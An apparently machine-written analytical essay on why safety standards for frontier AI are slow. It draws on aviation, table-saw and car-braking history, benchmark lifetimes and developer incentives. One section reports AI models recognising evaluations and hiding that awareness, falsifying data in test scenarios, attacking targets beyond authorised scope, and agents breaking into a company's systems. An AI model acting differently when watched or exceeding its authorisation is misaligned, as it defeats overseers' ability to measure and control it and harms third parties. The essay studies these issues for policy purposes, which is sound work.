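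### Fixing numbers now or standardising procedure first

Critics of vague thresholds want standards bodies to replace those thresholds soon. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a test from the British government's 2023 paper on frontier safety: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. The phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", from an early OpenAI framework, would fail that test.

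Pistillo proposes to break each dangerous ability into precursors, simpler skills that a model needs to have the full ability. Developers would first agree on a list of precursors through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. A body such as ISO or NIST would then turn the list into a standard. Evaluators could test for precursors before the dangerous ability appeared, and the skills would be specific enough for people to agree on the results. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that each precursor is indispensable. If a model can reach the same ability by another route or with an outside tool, it could show none of the precursors and still be dangerous.

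In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general limit can be right because, as Bisconti and Galisai also argue, the right numbers depend on how people use a system. The paper proposes standardising principles and vocabulary for all systems, writing separate standards for each domain, and keeping a repository of tests that developers can add to. For frontier models, which have no single use, each domain could be a kind of harm, with separate limits for biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control.

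NIST and the international network have begun with procedure and left numerical limits for later. The argument for this order is that setting a limit too early can do harm. A developer can present passing a lax limit as proof of safety, and if the measurement behind the limit is unreliable, the result depends on choices that nobody has standardised. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

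The case against waiting is that developers might keep setting their own limits indefinitely, and researchers would have less reason to improve a measurement that no decision depended on.

People disagree partly because they have different measurements in mind. For attacks on safeguards, a standards body could reasonably set numbers now if it also specifies the conversations, the testers' effort and the scoring rule. It could make the first consequence of a bad result a review instead of a ban, which would limit the harm from a poorly chosen number. Cisco has proposed a rule of this kind, under which people would review a model before deployment if the success rate of multi-message attacks exceeds that of single prompts by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models it tested exceeded that margin.

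Standards for time horizons and uplift should specify the test procedure before setting a limit, because laboratories applying the same limit would currently reach different verdicts on the same model. Standards bodies could check whether a limit is workable by asking several laboratories to test one model independently under the same written procedure. If the results differ by more than the gap between a safe model and a dangerous one, no limit will work yet. If they agree closely, the remaining question is how much risk to accept, which better measurement won't answer.

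## Slow research and tests that go out of date

Better measurement can require years of research, even when everyone agrees on the hazard. After a fuel tank explosion destroyed an airliner in 1996, the FAA took about six years to show that a cheap remedy existed and another six to require one. Evaluators of frontier models have a further problem because developers release new models while researchers are still studying the old ones.

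### Inert gas in fuel tanks

On 17 July 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The tank held almost no liquid fuel but contained flammable vapour. Investigators never found out what ignited it. That December the NTSB recommended making the vapour in airliners' tanks less flammable.

Engineers already knew one way to do this, called inerting, which replaces the oxygen in a tank with a gas such as nitrogen so that the vapour cannot burn. Military aircraft have used it since the Second World War, at first with engine exhaust, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But the military systems were heavy, complex and expensive, and engineers had designed them for short flights rather than an airliner's long hours of daily use.

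The FAA first concentrated on preventing sparks. According to FlightGlobal, the agency held that removing every source of ignition would prevent explosions, and that inerting cost too much for so rare an event. In May 2001 it issued *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review*, a rule requiring companies to show that nothing in their tank designs could ignite the vapour.

Two advisory groups studied inerting in the meantime. The first considered carbon dioxide, dry ice, nitrogen and exhaust gas, and thought that pumping in gas from equipment on the ground might be the cheapest method (FAA (1998)). The second had to work out what a rule would cost. Airlines, manufacturers, a pilots' union, the oil industry and others joined the FAA in submitting the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001), which advised against a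 rule. The group reached that conclusion "under much contention", according to the FAA's *Fuel Tank Protection*.

FlightGlobal reported that the group's draft did recommend more research into practical systems. But Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chair, was disappointed. A Thai Airways 737 had exploded on the ground in Bangkok that March.

In 2002 FAA researchers, who had been working with Boeing, tested a prototype onboard inerting system. Such a system passes compressed air from the engines through a membrane that separates nitrogen from oxygen. AVweb's *A Decade Later FAA Moves on Exploding Fuel Tanks* explains that the nitrogen goes into the fuel tank and the oxygen goes overboard. A version installed in a 747 for ground tests weighed 73 kg, and FlightGlobal wrote that it contradicted the studies that had called onboard inerting too complex and costly. AVweb put the cost of the planned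 rule at roughly $220,000 per aircraft.

The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and issued the final version, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, in July 2008. It estimated that the vapour in a heated centre tank was explosive 12 to 24 percent of the time. The proposal set a limit of 3 percent for tanks in the fuselage that crews normally empty in flight, and it let manufacturers meet the limit by any method. The agency expected the final rule to affect about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 new ones, and it described inerting as "vastly cheaper than originally thought".

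### Whether the problem was hard

A 2011 opinion piece in AIN put the delay at 14 years and called it "unfathomable", noting that NASA had put a man on the moon in eight. The research took less than half of the 14 years, since the prototype passed its first tests about six years after the accident. The rest was spent refining the system, writing the rule and arguing over its cost.

Even six years may have been too long. Two groups of specialists looked for an affordable system and did not find one, which is the evidence that the problem was hard, but they priced only existing designs and had not been asked to build a better one. When FAA engineers tried, they had a working prototype within about 18 months of the second group's report. The agency says that seven years of intensive research preceded its 2005 proposal, which puts the start around 1998. SpaceDaily calls the September 2001 attacks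 the catalyst for the work by the FAA and NASA, but by the FAA's dates, the attacks could only have sped up a project that was already three years old.

Before 1998 hardly anyone had a reason to develop a light inerting system for airliners. Fuel tank explosions had damaged or destroyed aircraft since 1960 (the FAA counted 18 such aircraft in 2008), but no rule limited flammable vapour, so a manufacturer that solved the problem would have had few customers. Ordering the research in 1990, when a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded in Manila, would probably have produced a system several years earlier. It is hard to say how many years, because the membranes may not have been good enough at the time.

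The FAA could learn some of what it needed to know only by waiting, and a bigger research budget in 1997 would not have sped this up much. New ignition hazards kept turning up after manufacturers had finished the reviews that the 2001 rule required. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited leaking fuel. A fuel pump designed to the strictest new requirements arced during a certification test. The agency concluded from cases like these that it was unlikely ever to find every source of ignition, and that the fuel vapour itself had to be made less flammable.

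Fuel tank researchers had the great advantage that jet fuel burned the same way in 2008 as in 1996. A measurement from 2002 was still valid when the FAA wrote the rule and in December 2017, when the last airliners had to comply.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Measurements of AI models go out of date much faster. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work with dangerous uses. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

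From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

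Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. The difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

The AI group in the trial still had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

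Hong and colleagues had planned for many more participants to succeed, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula suggests that a 90 percent chance would have required around 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as the trial had.

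The models changed during the trial, with participants getting GPT-5 for the last 16 days and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. Claude Opus 5 followed in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Anthropic no longer gives the assurance about biological misuse that it gave for its 2025 models.

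No laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models appears to have been published, so a regulator that wants evidence from a physical laboratory has to rely on results for models that are more than a year old. But the internet group's success rate doesn't depend on any AI model, so the next researchers can still use it to decide how many participants they need. They can also record each step a participant completes, which in the earlier trial revealed differences that the pass-or-fail measure missed.

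### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks are quicker to run than trials, but they now become too easy for models within a year or two. The table shows three difficult ones. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive environments that come without instructions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The last score for each is GPT-6 Astra's. The ARC-AGI-2 score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, while the groups that run the other two tests scored the model themselves.

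| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Score in September 2026 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | 95.0% | about 17 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% | about 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% | under 6 months |

The model has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with two sets of supporting software. The higher score came with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, and the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies. Depending on which score is used, one can reasonably conclude that the test went out of date after half a year or that it is still somewhat useful.

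These lifetimes are not typical, because benchmarks get attention when models suddenly master them, and a benchmark that no model has mastered has no lifetime to report yet. None of the three directly measures a dangerous ability. But all three were meant to last, and an ISO committee on its shortest track, 18 months, would have published a standard based on any of them only after scores had risen this far.

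A test is saturated when models answer nearly every question correctly. Saturation is less of a problem for a safety limit than for a ranking. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 percent on a test of dangerous skills. The test would still show that a model scoring 98 percent needed them. But it couldn't show whether next year's model, also at 98 percent, was much more dangerous, so the standard would need a harder test and a second limit by then.

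Benchmarks also contain mistakes that take a long time to find. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after human reviewers had screened them. In February 2026, about 18 months later, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 percent of the whole set, not counting any faults in the unaudited problems. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

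FrontierMath had a similar history. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, released a version that addressed errors in 42 percent of all its problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

Developers and buyers had compared models on these scores for well over a year before the corrections. A binding standard would have made the faulty problems legal requirements. If it had required 90 percent correct on SWE-bench Verified, for example, a capable model could have failed while one that had memorised the expected answers passed. Such errors are found because many people use the tests, so a period of open use before a benchmark enters a standard would catch some of them, but it would also use up part of the benchmark's short life.

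### Nine doublings in 36 months

A rough calculation shows how far models could move while a committee works. In 2026 both AISI and Anthropic estimated that the time horizon of frontier models, the length of task they can complete, was doubling about every four months. A committee on ISO's 36-month track would see

36 / 4 = 9 doublings, and 2<sup>9</sup> = 512.

If models could complete one-hour tasks when the committee started, they could complete 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, when it published. This estimate depends heavily on the doubling time.

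| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 times | 256 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 6 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 4 times | 8 times |

The doubling time in METR's series is about seven months from 2019 to 2025 and about three months since 2024, so past data give some support to every row except the last.

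The factor of 512 is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold for three more years, and nobody can confirm it even for the newest models, because METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At four months per doubling, the gap between METR's lowest and highest scores for GPT-5.6 Sol alone equals about a year and a half of progress. The figures also describe mostly software tasks. A model that can handle tasks 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous, and it may be no better at helping someone in a biology laboratory. Committees can also revise a draft while they work on it.

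Even eightfold growth would make some kinds of requirements obsolete. A fixed list of tasks would become too easy. A fixed amount of elicitation, such as 40 hours by a skilled tester, might no longer be enough as people learned new ways to get more out of a model. A rule that named particular testing software would probably be out of date before it took effect.

Other requirements do not depend on how able the model is. Evaluators can always report their settings and confidence intervals, keep complete records, and let a second laboratory repeat the test, and developers can retest a model after a major change. Limits can also last if they describe the harm instead of the technology. The FAA limited how often a fuel tank may contain flammable vapour and let manufacturers choose the equipment. A limit on the uplift that a model gives beginners would work the same way. It could stay in force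 for years while evaluators replaced the tasks, although each new set of tasks would need its own research to show that it measured the same thing.

### Models that recognise tests

Newer models can also make old tests unreliable by recognising them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can tell a test from real use and may then behave differently. The term does not imply consciousness, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) explicitly makes no claim that models are conscious.

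*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

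This is close to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Models also judged transcripts partly by which company's model had written them, which could change the models' ranking. Nobody has checked whether the models answer the question honestly.

Researchers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions a test. The table gives both kinds of measurement for successive models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's figures for Claude. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes results from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

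| Measurement | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.5% |
| Mentions being tested without being asked | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Reasoning shows awareness, simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Reasoning shows awareness, Apollo's deception tests | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |

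With the most reasoning effort, Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6 percent.

The two Claude rows are the most troubling because Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor at identifying tests but mentioned them much less often. An evaluator who only read its output would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had an awareness of tests that was "significant, and not always verbalized". Looking inside a model can reveal some of what it leaves out. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a study that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, against less than 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. But outside researchers usually can't look inside a closed model.

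Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many seriously misaligned actions as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was just as large when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company could exclude only awareness that the models had put into words.

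How wrong a result could be depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.5 percent, half the true rate. An error of that size would be acceptable for most safety decisions. If it recognises 99 tests in 100, they will measure 0.01 percent and be wrong by a factor of 100. Rates of recognition like those in the table would be manageable if they included every case, but they count only the cases in which the model says it recognises a test, so the true rates could be higher. Recognition is also likely to be most common in the scenarios that matter most, since an obvious chance to misbehave looks like a test.

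Results are hard to compare over time when models can recognise tests. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had little time. A standard that used the same scenarios for ten years would show steady improvement whether models were becoming safer or only better at recognising the scenarios.

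Models can also behave worse because they believe their environment is simulated. AISI put Astra in simulated cyber tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. The result still matters because, in earlier incidents, models from other developers said that real parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their instructions.

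OpenAI had tested Astra for much the same fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI published both this result and Astra's 60 attacks in AISI's test at the same launch. A test written in response to one incident may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a slightly different situation, even a few weeks later.

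### Staff, money and access

Keeping tests current therefore takes a steady supply of new tests and of people to write, run and check them. Trials with human participants are the most expensive kind. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. A trial with 430 people in each group would need more than five times as many hours. Governments could afford such a trial, but as with inerting, somebody would have to order it. The funders of the 2025 trial included the developers' own Frontier Model Forum.

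Money doesn't buy access to models, because developers control that access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's replay of past work is one of the better answers to evaluation awareness because it uses real tasks, but an outside group could not have done it without OpenAI's private records. Li and colleagues had to collect their examples of real use from public sources, and they concede that these are unlikely to match any company's actual traffic.

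AI tools could relieve the shortage of staff, and already do in some kinds of evaluation. In OpenAI's replay, one AI model simulated the software tools that Astra tried to use, and another flagged the misbehaviour. No team of people could have simulated and read all 54,218 tasks. AISI used other models to simulate the entire network in its cyber tests. With methods like these, evaluators can plausibly cut the time it takes to build an evaluation from months to weeks.

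AI speeds up research less when the work has to wait for people or cells. The biology trial's paper appeared 237 days after the first session, and 180 of those days came after the laboratory work had finished. If AI had cut that later period by nine-tenths, the paper would have appeared in about 75 days, roughly three times as fast. That would have been well worth doing, because the paper would have described models that were still current. But no tool would have shortened the eight weeks in the laboratory, and part of the 180 days passed while an advisory board decided whether the results were safe to publish.

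Tests that AI models build can also be easier to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra also sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in AISI's simulations. Evaluators who produce tests faster will need to spend some of the time they save on making the tests more realistic.

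Developers use the same AI tools to build the next model. If AI doubles the speed of both evaluation research and model development, a test that takes a year to write today will take six months, but models will advance as much in those six months as they now do in a year.

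## How the incentives of manufacturers and AI developers affect standards

AI developers can shape a testing standard before anyone drafts one, because they control access to their models. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo three days with Astra. Manufacturers of older products had similar advantages. They held much of the cost and accident data that regulators needed, and their engineers often sat on the drafting committee. They also paid for the redesigns that safety standards required.

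Suppose a company saves an amount *S* for each year that a standard does not apply to it. During that year it runs a chance *p* of having to pay damages *D* for an injury that the standard would have prevented, and it loses sales worth *T* because customers trust it less. Delay pays when

*S* > *pD* + *T*

An injured person's losses affect a company's profits only if a court makes the company pay for them or customers hear about them. A manager who cares about injuries may still delay a safety measure, because a competitor that spends nothing on it can charge less.

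### Table saws that stop on touching skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. About 30,000 Americans went to an emergency department in 2021 after touching the blade, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for consumer goods.

In the early 2000s the inventor Stephen Gass developed a saw that detects skin electrically and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. According to *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic*, Gass negotiated with several saw makers for years, but none agreed to a licence. Gass says in KUNC's *If Table Saws Can Be Safer, Why Aren't They?* (2011) that they told him "safety doesn't sell".

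Industry executives gave more detailed reasons in LAist's *Making the Case for a Safer Table Saw*. Retooling would cost tens of millions of dollars, and buyers might not pay the higher price. Fitting the brake to one line of saws could also create liability for the others, presumably because someone hurt by an ordinary saw could cite the safer one as proof that the company knew how to prevent the injury. The threat of lawsuits therefore discouraged companies from going first, even though it normally makes delay more expensive.

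Gass's company, SawStop, estimated that its device would add about $100 to the cost of making each saw, before royalties, when the cheapest saws sold for around $100 (LAist's *Sharp Edge* gives both figures). That is a steep increase for a shopper, but probably a good investment. The CPSC expected a rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, and Americans had about 10 million table saws in use. That is about one injury per 200 years of use for each saw, or a 5 percent chance over ten years. Paying $100 to remove that risk is worthwhile if an average injury costs more than $2,000. National Consumers League figures imply an average of more than $70,000 (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*). Even if royalties and shop margins tripled the $100, the device would easily pay for itself. But the savings go to users, their insurers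 and their employers, not to the manufacturer.

Gass and his partners asked the CPSC in April 2003 to make such systems compulsory, and began selling their own saw the next year.

| Step | Date | Time since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC starts work on a rule | October 2011 | 8 years 6 months |
| First proposed rule | May 2017 | 14 years 1 month |
| Revised proposal | November 2023 | 20 years 7 months |
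| Withdrawal | September 2025 | 22 years 5 months |

For at least the last eight of those years, the CPSC had a testable safety criterion for table saws, while NHTSA still has none for alcohol detectors. The proposed criterion allowed a cut of at most 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger approached the blade at one metre per second. UL, a private body that writes product safety standards, had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres are usually much harder to treat, and CPSC staff subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin. The staff built a test rig and tested two saws, both of which passed. SawStop's cut the probe by 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres, and a Bosch saw with a different safety system cut it by 1.8 to 2.5. The agency also estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

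UL had held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding a similar limit to its voluntary standard. Both proposals failed, although CPSC staff supported them. The standard kept the blade guard requirement that had applied since 2010. The CPSC estimates that injuries stayed about the same, at 30,100 in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. The rate per saw in use declined, but the change was not statistically significant. Many users take the guard off to see the blade or make certain cuts. In the manufacturers' data on 299 accidents, more than half of the people hurt on saws with the newer guard had removed it.

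The voluntary standard still helped the manufacturers because, by law, the CPSC can issue a rule only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or that companies are unlikely to follow it. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* makes the manufacturers' case on this basis, arguing that voluntary standards are working. The agency needed years of injury records to answer this argument.

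### The patent holder's interest

SawStop had as large a financial stake in a rule as its competitors did, because it owned the patents and a rule might force every other manufacturer to pay it. Manufacturers complained that Gass wanted an 8 percent royalty and would not cover their losses if the design failed.

By 2011, SawStop no longer had a financial incentive to sell licences. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes Gass's letter to Grizzly, a manufacturer that wanted a licence. Gass wrote that royalties from Grizzly would earn SawStop less than selling the same number of saws itself. He added that if the CPSC required the technology, SawStop would license it to all manufacturers on equal terms.

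When Bosch released a saw with its own system, SawStop filed a patent complaint with the International Trade Commission, which barred Bosch from importing the saw in January 2017. By the time the CPSC published its first proposal four months later, one of the two saws that met its criterion was no longer available.

In February 2024, SawStop pledged to give up a patent that opponents had called their main obstacle, but only once a safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Commissioners Feldman and Dziak were unimpressed, and pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* that the company owned more than 100 patents and had just started a lawsuit involving Felder, another potential competitor.

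CPSC dropped the rule in August 2025, when Peter Feldman was acting chair. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. The Federal Register notice (2025) says that any future attempt would need a new proposal.

The worry about competition was reasonable, but SawStop's market power depended partly on there being no rule, because Gass had offered equal licences on the condition that there was one. The agency could have tested his offer by asking for binding licence terms before it finished the rule. At a hearing, commissioners asked SawStop's chief executive to commit to licensing, and he called the topic "moot".

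SawStop also believed that its competitors had agreed to shut it out, and sued them in February 2014. Benedict explains in the Wake Forest Law Review that an appeals court in 2015 let the boycott claim proceed but upheld the dismissal of claims about standard-setting. The ruling did not establish collusion, and each manufacturer had enough reason to refuse a licence on its own.

### Automatic emergency braking

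Carmakers openly agreed on a safety measure, automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. In 1995, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to study collision warnings in commercial fleets. It closed the request in 1999, judging the lack of progress unacceptable. In 2001, it asked NHTSA to set performance standards for collision warnings and require the warnings in all new passenger cars.

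NHTSA funded research but did not require automatic braking. In September 2015 ten carmakers promised to make it standard by 2022, and by March 2016 twenty had made the promise. The promised performance was low, as NTSB (2023) explained in a comment on the later rule. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 25 miles per hour had to slow by only 10, so it could still hit the vehicle at 15. The board expected this to have "an almost negligible impact on fatalities", because most deadly crashes happen at higher speeds.

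Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in November 2021. In June 2023, NHTSA proposed requiring cars to avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 miles per hour, and with pedestrians at up to 40, in daylight and in the dark. The agency issued the final rule in 2024 and has since moved the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, 30 years after the 2001 recommendation.

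The voluntary commitment cannot explain the delay before 2015, because NHTSA had not acted on the NTSB's request even before any commitment existed. After that, the commitment probably reduced some of the pressure on NHTSA to make a rule. The NTSB itself closed its 2001 request in 2015 as met by an acceptable alternative and asked carmakers directly to fit the systems. More than seven years then passed between the twenty companies' promise and NHTSA's proposal, which NHTSA made only because Congress had ordered it.

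The 2024 rule took about two and a half years from the Act to the final text, and its original deadline was a little over five years after that. At the same pace, a rule begun in March 2016 would have applied from about the start of 2024, two years after the date in the commitment and more than seven years before the present deadline. It would probably have been weaker than the 2024 rule, because sensors were worse in 2016.

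The voluntary commitment most likely delivered a small benefit sooner and a large one later. It also put braking systems into ordinary cars, which gave engineers experience with them and made a stricter rule easier to write. No voluntary programme has done the same for alcohol detectors. The commitment would have been much better if the companies had agreed in advance to raise the test speed every few years.

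### Two companies deciding how long to test

AI developers compete on release dates as well as price, which makes delaying a release for testing more expensive. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model. Together they will earn $1 billion from this generation of models, split equally if they release at the same time. Thorough testing costs a company $20 million and takes two months. If only one company does it, the other releases first and takes $100 million of its business.

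Thorough testing also reduces a model's chance of causing a serious incident from 10 percent to 2 percent. An incident costs each company $500 million, whichever one caused it, because customers stop trusting both. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars.

| | B tests thoroughly | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | A 460, B 460 | A 320, B 540 |
| A tests briefly | A 540, B 320 | A 400, B 400 |

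If both test thoroughly, for example, each earns 500 − 20 − (0.02 + 0.02) × 500 = 460.

Company A earns $80 million more by testing briefly, whatever Company B does. It gains $100 million in business and saves $20 million on tests, while the extra risk of an incident costs it $40 million. B faces the same choice, so both test briefly and earn $400 million each. Each would earn $60 million more if a rule made both test thoroughly. But a company that promised on its own to test thoroughly would earn $80 million less.

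The value of being first matters most in this example. If an early release gained a company less than $20 million, both companies would test thoroughly without any rule. Liability could have the same effect if the company that caused an incident had to pay more than $1 billion in additional damages, because the extra 8 percent risk would then cost it more than the $80 million it gained. The example leaves out harm to the public, which a company has little reason to count unless it has to pay for it.

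A rule would have to cover every serious competitor. If it covered only two companies, a third could release first and take business from both. Someone would also have to check that the companies did the required testing, because each would still gain by secretly doing less.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whether or not its competitors also paused. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

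The change makes sense from the company's position in the table, because a developer that pauses alone loses business and lowers the overall risk only a little. But the condition removes the pledge when competition is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut testing short. The old pledge at least put pressure on competitors to match it.

The blogger thezvi writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still promises to stop if the company can no longer build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would know when that point had come. A standard that set a limit could define it, and Anthropic would then no longer be the only judge of whether it had kept its promise.

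### What outside evaluators get

Developers already let outsiders test their models, but usually not for long. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
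| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only METR's work on GPT-5 came close, as METR first got access to the model four weeks before release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

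An AI model compiled this list from public documents, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The list also leaves out tests of undisclosed length, so the typical period could be longer or shorter. The pattern still fits the two-company example, since each extra week of outside testing either delays the release or requires testing to start before the model is finished.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators much closer access, letting them work inside the company much as an employee would. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Within a week, outside experts set out their conditions in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

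Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), based on unnamed sources, reports that in negotiations with evaluators, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The talks were still changing at the time, so the final terms may differ.

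Some of these protections are reasonable, because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. But one of the people who spoke to Reuters said that outsiders can need the same information a company regards as secret to judge a model's risk. If the company decides what to black out, it can remove embarrassing findings along with real secrets. A neutral third party could settle disputes over what to black out, and a standard could list in advance the results that evaluators may always publish.

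The companies also choose their evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between the two, with potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about being denied access to the next model, even if nobody has threatened it. This affects standards because committees rely on evaluators for evidence about which tests work.

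### Industry's weight on the European committee

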